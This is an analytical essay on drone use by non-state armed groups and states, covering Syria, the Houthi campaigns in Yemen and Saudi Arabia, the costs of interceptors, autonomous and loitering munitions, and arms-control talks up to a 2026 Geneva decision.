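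Most of the evidence favours the longer distance. In January the Russian ministry had said the drones took off more than 50 kilometres (31 miles) from their targets and could have flown from about 100 kilometres away. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found that at least two of three recovered drones were undoubtedly home-made. The drones Konashenkov displayed in August had wingspans of up to 3.5 metres, and one was wooden. These were small aeroplanes, so their range cannot be judged by that of a typical camera quadcopter. Atherton had made the same point about the Islamic State's workshop in Ramadi, which he mentioned again in the Hmeymim article.

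Tyler Rogoway, editor of The War Zone, suggested that Russia's defence ministry might have claimed a long range for the drones to make the area around the base look secure. The ministry also published maps of flight routes that it said it had taken from captured drones, but DFRLab found that the ministry offered no concrete evidence for its claims.

The reported launch sites are more convincing evidence. An analyst at the International Crisis Group said in August 2018 that the Russians believed the drones came from around the town of Jisr al-Shughur. A later Russian statement, published by UAS Vision, named Khan Sheikhoun and al-Latamna. All three are roughly 55 to 65 kilometres from the base. Some launches may have been nearer, since TASS's *Russian servicemen in Syria shoot down drone near Hmeymim base* (2018) traces the drone of 9 August to northern Latakia, the province in which the base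 lies. The claim of more than 50 kilometres is therefore plausible for most of the drones, and much easier to believe than that attackers repeatedly got within three miles of a guarded airbase. The figure of 100 kilometres remains unproven.

Russia also claimed that the militants must have had help from a technologically advanced country, hinting first at the United States and later at Ukraine. VOA, the American government broadcaster, reported that Bellingcat called the claim that they needed a state's support "dubious". The Daily Beast found home-made drones for sale in an online arms market that rebels ran in Idlib. This evidence fits Atherton's view that non-state armed groups could make such drones from cheap parts better than it fits Russia's claim.

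### The price of stopping a drone

Atherton mainly argued that an attack could be worthwhile even if the defenders destroyed every drone. A drone with a camera might send back pictures of the defences first, which would help with the next attack. The threat of more attacks might provoke a reaction, as it had in Venezuela. Even without these benefits, the drone was probably cheaper than whatever had stopped it, and if that was a missile, "almost certainly orders of magnitude cheaper".

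He gave no prices in this article, but he did in two others. The commercial drone in Caracas cost about $5,000. A Patriot interceptor, the American missile that Saudi Arabia uses, cost about $3 million according to his 2017 article on Yemen. One interceptor cost as much as 600 of the drones. If the defenders jammed half the drones and fired one Patriot at each of the rest, they would still spend $300 for every dollar the attackers spent.

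At Hmeymim the difference in cost must have been smaller, though nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it. The Russians used Pantsirs, which have guns as well as missiles, and in January they stopped nearly half of the drones electronically. The home-made drones may have cost more or less than $5,000.

The comparison also leaves out the value of what the missile protects. Suppose a drone has a one-in-ten chance of destroying an aircraft if nobody stops it. A $3 million interceptor is then worth firing if the aircraft is worth more than $30 million, even though the interceptor costs more than the drone. A modern fighter can easily cost that much. A shortage of interceptors is a more serious problem, because factories cannot replace them quickly and any fired at drones are unavailable against the next ballistic missile.

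Some evidence suggests that the attacks on Hmeymim provoked an expensive reaction from Russia. Another instalment of DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, published in November 2018, used satellite images to show Russia building aircraft shelters at the base. But shelters also protect aircraft from mortars and rockets, so drones may not have been the only reason for building them.

The reaction to drone attacks can also hurt the attackers. Atherton suggested that the drones might give Syria and Russia a pretext for more strikes on Idlib, and Russia's mission to NATO was already making that case. He could have counted this against the cost argument, but did not. A militant group gains little by forcing its enemy to buy shelters if the same attacks help justify an offensive against the group's territory.

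The drone attacks continued anyway. Russia later claimed to have destroyed 118 drones near Hmeymim in two years. Iran-linked media reported another attack in February 2025, after Assad's fall, but The Moscow Times could not immediately verify the video (*Russian Air Base in Syria Attacked by Drones*, 2025).

### Iranian drones in Yemen

Atherton had made a version of the cost argument more than a year earlier in *Iran built a guided missile in a drone’s body for rebels*, a Popular Science article about the Houthis. It appeared in March 2017, a week after the investigation it describes, Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017). The investigators had examined Qasef-1 drones, which the Houthis said they had designed and made themselves.

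The evidence convinced Atherton that Iran had made the Qasef-1s. Tim Michetti, an adviser to Conflict Armament Research, told him that the serial number of a gyroscope from one Qasef-1 was within 80 of that of a gyroscope from an Iranian drone recovered in Iraq, so both had probably come from the same order. The Qasef-1s had no cameras or landing gear, and Atherton concluded that they were meant to be used once, to crash into the radars that guide Patriot missiles so that other missiles could get through. He compared them with Israel's Harop, a loitering munition, which stays in the air while a target is sought and then destroys itself in the attack. The Qasef-1 was simpler because it flew to a position set in advance.

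In this article Atherton called the $3 million Patriots "something of a mismatch for inexpensive drones", but he gave no price for the Qasef-1. He ended by observing that cheap drones were giving non-state armed groups abilities that had once belonged mostly to states. That was true in general, but the Qasef-1 was a poor example because insurgents could not have bought one commercially. As the article explained, a state had designed and built it and supplied it to an ally.

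The same difficulty affects most of what the Houthis have done since. They set up large-scale drone production around 2018 using Iranian technology, according to ACLED's *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024). They also hold territory with room for workshops and launch sites, which most armed groups lack. Their campaign is a good test of whether inexpensive drones can wear down expensive defences, but weak evidence of what a group could do with commercial drones.

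The Houthis later added commercial drones. In March 2021 they unveiled the Rujum, an adapted Chinese civilian drone with six rotors that drops small explosives and returns for reuse. They have also armed DJI's Mavic and Matrice models. ACLED found that Houthi drone attacks inside Yemen rose by half between 2020 and 2021, and that these cheaper drones gradually replaced the larger Iranian designs at the front. The Houthis mostly kept the larger drones for distant targets and used the commercial ones much as the Islamic State had in Mosul.

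### Al-Anad and Abqaiq

On 10 January 2019 a Houthi drone exploded above a military parade at al-Anad, a Yemeni government base near Aden. It killed the head of military intelligence, Saleh Tamah, and several others. *Yemen Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the death toll at six, while ACLED later counted eight.

The attack resembled the one in Caracas five months earlier, with a drone, a parade and senior officials in the open, but this time the drone killed officials, partly because of the kind of weapon it was. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* identifies it as a Qasef-1 or the nearly identical Qasef-2K. A Houthi spokesman said it carried 70 to 100 kilograms of explosives, which is hard to believe because the Houthis had earlier given the Qasef-1's load as 66 pounds, or 30 kilograms. Even the lower figure is more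 than 30 times the reported charge on each drone in Caracas. The drone was simple by military standards but well beyond a hobbyist's, so the title of the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Low-Tech, High-Reward* (2019) describes the attack's result better than the weapon.

That August the Houthis attacked another parade, in Aden, with a drone and a ballistic missile, killing at least 36 people. ACLED found that such combined attacks on military camps were three times as deadly as attacks with drones alone.

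On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. The attack briefly stopped more than half of Saudi Arabia's oil output, or nearly 5 percent of the world's supply. The Saudi defence ministry counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, according to a Defense News report excerpted in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Are air defense systems ready to confront drone swarms?* (2019).

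The Houthis said they had attacked Abqaiq with drones. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2019) concluded that they probably had not, and noted that the attackers had apparently picked out valuable equipment that would be hard to replace. American and Saudi officials blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. ACLED calls the attack a joint Houthi-Iranian operation. It shows that relatively inexpensive weapons can get past expensive defences. But a state probably carried it out or at least took part, so it is a poor example of what a non-state armed group can achieve with cheap drones, though people often use it as one.

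### What a thousand attacks achieved

ACLED recorded more than 1,000 Houthi attacks with armed drones between September 2016 and June 2024, and more than 700 deaths directly caused by them. Only ten of the attacks took place in 2016 and 2017, the period Atherton wrote about.

The total does not measure how many attacks used commercial drones. ACLED classes 470 as attacks by one-way drones, mostly of Iranian design, and 155 as attacks by reusable ones. It could not determine the type of drone in another 479. One-way drones made up three-quarters of the attacks where the type was known, but small drones at the front may well be common among the unknown cases. Some of the events are also disputed, including the July 2018 attack on Abu Dhabi's airport.

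The figures support Atherton's cost argument better in some places than in others, and they fit it well at sea. From November 2023 the Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea and nearby waters in response to the war in Gaza. International naval forces intercepted 75 percent of the drone attacks, compared with about 16 percent of the missile attacks, and drones accounted for only one in five hits. ACLED argues that hitting ships was a secondary aim. Even drones that failed made the route dangerous and led defenders to use expensive weapons.

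In Saudi Arabia the drones did more damage by getting through than by making the Saudis spend money on interceptors. The Saudis intercepted only 20 percent of the drone attacks on their oil and gas facilities between 2018 and 2022. ACLED credits the cross-border attacks with helping to push Saudi Arabia and the Emirates into the truce of April 2022, though after seven years of war both countries had other reasons to want one.

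The clearest support for Atherton comes from attacks on Yemen's oil industry. In October and November 2022 the Houthis used a few drones against tankers and oil installations in government territory. The damage was negligible, but the government's oil exports stopped, at an estimated cost of more than $1 billion over ten months. Atherton had described almost exactly this at Hmeymim, a drone attack that succeeds without destroying anything. The Houthi attacks worked because the oil companies, unlike the Russian air force, could leave.

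Drones helped the Houthis much less in ground battles. The Houthis used them heavily on the west coast in 2018 but agreed to a ceasefire there. They also used them heavily around the city of Marib in 2021, where ACLED recorded half of that year's attacks, but failed to take the city.

### The war since 2025

The Houthis have kept trying to improve their drones, with help from abroad. Mukhtar (2025), in *New Technologies in Houthi Drones*, describes a smuggled shipment, seized that February by opposing Yemeni forces, whose contents suggested planned upgrades. Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025) reports an attempt to extend the drones' range with hydrogen power, which its investigators believed no other non-state armed group had tried. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, observes that killing Houthi leaders and intercepting Iranian supplies seem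 to weaken the group only temporarily. State supply has therefore been harder to cut off than one might expect, given that it depends on one main patron.

But missiles and boats have remained important. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two cargo ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C. According to the Middle East Forum's *To Defeat the Houthis, Saturate Yemen’s Air Space with Drones*, which argues for stronger action against the group, the Houthis used drone boats, missiles, rocket-propelled grenades and small arms.

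The calm that followed the 2022 truce largely held until July 2026, when the war between the United States and Iran helped restart the war in Yemen. The Houthis declared a ban on Saudi shipping and attacked tankers and oil facilities, according to Xinhua's *Houthi drone strike kills 3 soldiers amid escalation in Yemen* (2026). Reuters reports in *Saudi-led coalition says Yemen's Houthis attacked gas facility* (2026) that Houthi missile and drone attacks have since led to the cancellation of most international flights to Riyadh, and that Saudi Arabia has postponed or cancelled major events, including football's Asian Cup.

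Saudi Arabia also seems to be running short of interceptors. In September two regional officials said it had asked France, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt for help defending against missiles and drones, according to Naharnet's *Saudis seek allies' help as missile defenses run low* (2026). In October it was moving batteries to protect palaces and energy sites, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in i24NEWS's *Saudi Arabia running low on interceptors to defend against Houthi missile strikes* (2026). In late November the coalition's spokesman, Turki al-Maliki, dismissed reports of a shortage, according to Pavithran, in *Houthi drone targets Saudi gas plant as coalition strikes Yemen*. But the requests for help suggest that there was a shortage, which a military spokesman would be unlikely to confirm during a war.

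Atherton's cost argument would lead us to expect such a shortage, but drones explain only part of it. In September, one of the officials said the Saudis had appealed to other countries because the United States' own stock was dwindling after six months of war with Iran. The Houthis were also firing many missiles, which did the worst damage. Missiles hit Riyadh's airport twice in October, killing at least 13 people and injuring hundreds. The drone attack on a gas plant at Khamis Mushait on 30 November caused only a limited fire and no injuries. On 5 December the coalition intercepted two drones and a ballistic missile, while another ballistic missile damaged a pier at Farasan port, according to Xinhua's *Saudi-led coalition reports Houthi attack on Farasan port, intercepts missile, drones* (2026). Without separate counts of the interceptors the Saudis have fired at drones and at missiles,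 nobody can say how much of the shortage the drones caused.

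## Autonomy, proliferation and arms control

No one has shown that any of the drones in Iraq, Caracas or Syria chose its own target. The Islamic State's pilots steered their quadcopters by video. The aircraft that attacked Russia's bases in Syria in January 2018 used preprogrammed GPS to reach a predetermined target, according to War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence. The autopilot of the Matrice 600, the model reported in Caracas, could have done the same. Waypoint navigation takes a drone to a set location, so it would not have followed the president if he had left the stage.

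An autonomous weapon selects its own target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the US military's definition of such weapons depends on the human's role, not the weapon's components. Many newer drones fall between remotely piloted and autonomous weapons. A pilot marks a target on a screen, and the drone keeps pursuing it even if the radio link fails. Because the pilot chose the target, the drone is not yet an autonomous weapon. It becomes one when software decides what in the camera's view to attack.

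### Killer robots and radio links

Three months after his piece on Hmeymim, Atherton (2018) published *Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* in the New York Times Magazine. The article begins with an imagined skirmish on the border between Estonia and Russia. A soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, a Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and within a second the robots on both sides are firing at people. The article then describes a real tracked robot from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics that can carry a machine gun and has target-tracking software. A person controls it, and Milrem insists that this will not change, but Atherton thought the components for an autonomous version were already there.

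Atherton wrote that the decision to use a lethal weapon against combatants "has always been a decision made by a human being", but that this might soon change. He also wrote that Britain and Israel already had missiles and drones that could attack a radar, vehicle or ship without a human giving the immediate command to fire. Since vehicles and ships usually have people in them, the two statements are compatible only if launching such a weapon counts as deciding to use it against them. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons is over whether that is enough.

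In a companion article for C4ISRNET, *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, Atherton (2018) explained why armies might want less human control. He called remotely piloted aircraft "an anomaly of open skies", since they work where there are no hostile aircraft and nobody is interfering with the radio signals. He gave Syria as a place where an army could no longer count on those conditions. A machine that may lose contact with its pilot has to do more by itself.

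### Loitering munitions

In a 2021 essay for Brookings, *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, Atherton described loitering munitions as a bridge between today's precision weapons, which rely more on human control, and a future of autonomous weapons. The earliest ones, from the 1980s, sought out and attacked the radars of anti-aircraft missile batteries so that pilots didn't have to. Armies have since increasingly used them against people.

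Atherton illustrated the difference with two weapons that attack anti-aircraft batteries. A person directs the American HARM missile at a target, and it flies for only about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles, so it has little time to find anything else. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles, so whoever launches it need not know where the radar is, or whether there is one. Atherton took this distinction from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who classes loitering munitions as fully autonomous because humans cannot intervene while the weapons search, decide and attack.

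That definition fits the Harpy but not every weapon in the essay, which calls the whole class "autonomous missiles". Atherton also includes the Switchblade, a small American weapon that flies for about 15 minutes and lets its user guide the attack by video. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most existing models as needing an operator's approval for each strike. The operator can also call off the attack. Advertising is weak evidence of what happens in combat, and Bode and Watts worry that approval may become nominal. They do see a trend towards more autonomy in targeting. Still, the Harpy predates many of the weapons that keep a person in charge, so the move from human control to autonomy has been less orderly than Atherton suggested.

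He also compared loitering munitions to mines. Both are explosives that people place in an environment to respond to whatever their sensors detect. A pressure-sensitive landmine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and an algorithm that turns sensor data into an attack may also fail to do so. Atherton noted that a mine can stay active for decades, while a loitering munition is limited by its flight time, although some can land and refuel. The comparison leaves out that a mine stays where someone put it, whereas a Harpy can find its target hundreds of miles away, so its user knows less about what else is there.

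Errors can enter at each step. Unusual weather can make a camera fail, software can mistake a tree for a person or the reverse, and the program that directs the attack can misjudge the distance. People can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a little tape on a 35 mph sign and got a Tesla to speed up towards 85. OpenAI showed that a handwritten note reading "iPod" could make a vision system identify a piece of fruit as an iPod. Atherton cited a United Nations research institute's warning that false data could send a munition away from its target, and added that the munition might even return to where it was launched.

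These examples show that such systems can fail, but not how often a weapon would. An army that wants to obey the laws of war needs weapons that can distinguish soldiers from farmers, but poor accuracy is less of an obstacle to a terrorist group that means to attack a crowd. Such groups are the users this technology's critics fear most.

Atherton makes only one statement about non-state groups in the Brookings essay, that "even nonstate actors have built improvised loitering munitions out of existing commercial drones", and gives no example. The statement is credible, since a pilot can keep a quadcopter in the air until a target appears and then crash the drone into it. But the pilot chooses the target, so the drone is no more autonomous than when it was bought.

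### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, Libyan government forces attacked retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel later wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted the troops down. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel added that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

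Unlike many people, Atherton did not take this as the first time a machine had killed someone autonomously. He wrote that the drones "may have included" a Kargu-2 and that it was hard to say definitively whether a robot had made the decision to kill. His caution was justified, because the panel's "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys, and its remark about programming describes only what the Kargu-2 could do. A person can also fly a Kargu-2 manually, according to a news report reproduced by the ICRC.

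### A ban or a human veto

Atherton discussed two remedies from the same United Nations institute. One was a full or partial moratorium on the weapons, which he thought would be hard to achieve because so many countries already had loitering munitions. China, Israel, Iran, Russia, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States made them, and others, including Azerbaijan, Germany and India, had bought them. Azerbaijan had just used them to destroy Armenian air defences in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which let it attack tanks with relative impunity. A country that cannot afford stealth aircraft has a strong reason to keep such a weapon. Atherton thought one possible approach was to restrict loitering munitions to their original job of attacking air defences.

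The other remedy was to have a soldier approve or refuse each target. That requires a working link between soldier and weapon, and these weapons are most useful where jamming has cut it. Without a link, the munition must either abort the attack or strike without approval. This is less of a problem where communications are good. Fortem, an American company, makes drones that catch other drones in nets. Adam Robertson, a co-founder, said that all its customers wanted a human in the loop, according to Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024). But a customer defending a site against drones can keep a human in the loop more easily than an army attacking through enemy jamming.

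### Russell's argument about civilian drones

The Brookings essay is mainly about governments, while *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, a 2022 World Economic Forum article by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, focuses on non-state actors. Commercial drones could already fly through dense obstacles and lock onto particular people. If someone adapted their software for killing, copies would spread and no government could recall them. Russell concluded that the only plausible countermeasure was to control the drones themselves.

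Russell's main concern was the use of autonomous weapons in large numbers. Every remotely piloted weapon needs a pilot, so a small group can use only a few at once. Autonomous weapons remove that limit, and Russell thought that large swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. He was not very worried about a handful of home-made autonomous weapons. He wrote that they would not be very different from the same number of remotely piloted ones, except that assassination might become easier because there would be no radio link to jam or trace.

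The war in Ukraine supports his premise about people. According to CSIS, a typical strike there takes three to six people for each small attack drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Autonomy would eliminate some of these jobs, but people would still have to buy, arm, transport and launch every aircraft. The Islamic State needed an international purchasing network to keep a much smaller fleet flying. An attack causing the millions of casualties Russell describes would therefore require an organisation with something like a factory, which a government would be more likely to notice than a pair of drones in a rented farmhouse.

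Russell wrote that non-state actors had received Kargu drones, which were used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. This example is doubtful because, in the panel's account, the government's side was on the offensive, though he may have been counting militias that fought for it. The case is better evidence that states and manufacturers spread these weapons than that armed groups can make them.

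### Slaughterbots and the drones of 2026

Russell had helped to make *Slaughterbots*, the best-known depiction of this danger. The short film, which the Future of Life Institute released in 2017, shows a swarm of tiny drones that use facial recognition to find people and kill them with small explosive charges. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study of whether such swarms are a realistic threat. Atherton wrote in his Defense News article on Caracas that slaughterbots had "several major hurdles to overcome" before they even began to resemble a realistic threat, but he did not say what the hurdles were.

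Guiding a drone without a pilot was one obvious hurdle, but it is now much easier. According to Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a Ukrainian module costing between $150 and $620 can fly a small drone through the last moments of an attack after it loses contact with its operator, provided the operator has already marked a visible target. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025) reports that this kind of guidance kept Ukraine's 117 drones locked on in Operation Spiderweb after jamming cut off their pilots.

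Michael Horowitz, who studies military technology, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that certain Ukrainian weapons may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit, and can continue to one if jamming begins in the last kilometre. The pilot still chooses the target if the software only keeps tracking what the pilot picked, but software that can switch to something else in the library is selecting a target itself, even if only for a few seconds.

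CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous drones have become. It says no one has fielded a drone that can handle everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, with Russia's V2U coming closest. Later it says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more precise and fits other reporting better. Activists at the United Nations say drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

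Atherton was therefore right about 2018, but his remark would be too dismissive today. A drone that finishes an attack without its pilot is now an ordinary and fairly cheap weapon. The other capabilities shown in the film are further off. Russell wrote in 2022 that fully autonomous drones still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry the necessary processing and power, though he expected special-purpose chips to shrink them to a few centimetres. There are no reports of anyone using thousands of palm-sized drones to hunt people by facial recognition.

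### Who gains from better onboard AI

The Carnegie AI Safety article argues that the advantage small groups seem to gain from cheap guidance could shift to large powers as software improves. Today's software mostly recognises objects and steers. A more capable system, built around a language model like those behind chatbots, could plan and carry out a whole mission, but only as well as its information allowed. The United States and China have satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply that information. Maven, the American military's data system, had 179 live feeds in 2024, which a small power could not copy even if it copied the model.

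This is persuasive for a war between armies. Finding a missile launcher that moved an hour ago takes a great deal of surveillance, and a drone can't do it with clever software alone. It is less persuasive for terrorism. The plotters in Caracas needed to know when and where Maduro would speak, and he was speaking at a military parade, which is a public event. Ukraine is a middle case because it has powerful allies but is not a superpower. According to CSIS, its battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. It now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, allied intelligence and civilians' reports.

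Money and skill may hold small groups back more than data does. GlobalSpec's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* points out that Ukraine's most advanced tactics required infrastructure and custom software, which fragmented groups and lone attackers may be unable to match. However, garage-sized workshops in Ukraine assemble many of the one-way attack drones, and the Combating Terrorism Center judges that the technology is within reach of larger, well-supported extremist groups.

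Felix Choussat (2026) expects competition between states to close the gap between their drones and those of non-state groups. Choussat compares drone defences to antibiotics because the more armies rely on jamming, the more they encourage their enemies to build drones that do not need a signal. Terrorists might then get weapons that states had paid to develop. This seems more likely than a small group inventing reliable target selection by itself, and it makes controls on military drones relevant to groups that started with hobby models.

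### What the existing rules reach

The Missile Technology Control Regime does little to restrict non-state groups that buy hobby drones. Under this informal arrangement, which dates from 1987, 35 governments limit sales of technology that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The use of drones by nonstate actors* (2019), the regime treats drones with payloads above 500 kilograms as the greatest threat and does not cover the small drones now entering wars. The Matrice 600, a commercial drone, carries about 5.5 kilograms.

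Export controls and arms treaties have a different weakness. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires governments to assess the risks before they allow weapons exports. Paddy Ginn, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime in 2026, argues that the treaty rests on the assumption that weapons are identifiable and move through military supply chains. But a group can lawfully buy motors, batteries and processors from different suppliers, and none of these is a weapon until someone assembles them. A finished camera drone is not a weapon either. Export licensing also does little to stop someone who buys a drone in their own country and carries it across the border, or smuggles it in pieces, as the Caracas plotters did.

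Ginn adds that tracing works badly for drones because users can replace any part, whereas a rifle keeps a marked receiver for decades. This is true of scratch-built drones but less so of complete commercial ones. Conflict Armament Research traced nine of the Islamic State's commercial drones by their serial numbers. Tracing can lead investigators to a supplier after an attack, but it does not prevent the first purchase.

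Of these measures, only the flight limits that manufacturers build into their software act directly on a hobby drone in a terrorist's hands. But users can get around the limits, which also don't affect home-made aircraft. Russell wanted all manufacturers of civilian drones to install flight limits and hardware kill switches, and to check who their customers were. Customer checks would make it harder for a group without connections to buy drones, but they would be less useful against the Islamic State, whose buyers hid behind real companies.

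Russell also wanted intelligence agencies to look for bulk purchases of components, citing the rules on uranium and industrial chemicals as precedents. But few people buy uranium, while drones are an ordinary consumer product. The Ploughshares Monitor put the number of commercial drones in service in the United States alone at 450,000 in 2019. Watching for bulk orders might expose someone preparing a swarm, but it would miss a purchase as small as the two drones used in Caracas.

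### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They were acting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions under it require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting them.

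Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker overnight. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol. By two in the morning the draft referred only to an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report published by ABC News also states that the result committed nobody to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called it a "significant achievement".

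Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the drones in Mosul, Caracas or Hmeymim, because people chose their targets. Armed groups also cannot join the convention. According to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*, some governments use this as a reason to avoid binding rules, since their non-state enemies would ignore such rules. But a treaty could still bind the suppliers. Russell argues that stopping groups from converting civilian drones makes little sense if they can get an autonomous weapon like the Kargu from its manufacturer.

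Non-state groups can also get drones on the black market. Ginn reports that organised crime groups in Europe are already acquiring drones diverted from the war in Ukraine, and that an Italian prosecutor warned in July 2026 of mafia groups doing so. If those drones come with automatic guidance, the buyer does not have to develop it. A treaty could require governments to secure their stocks and punish diversion, but the Geneva decision does not settle what the new instrument will contain or whether it will be legally binding.
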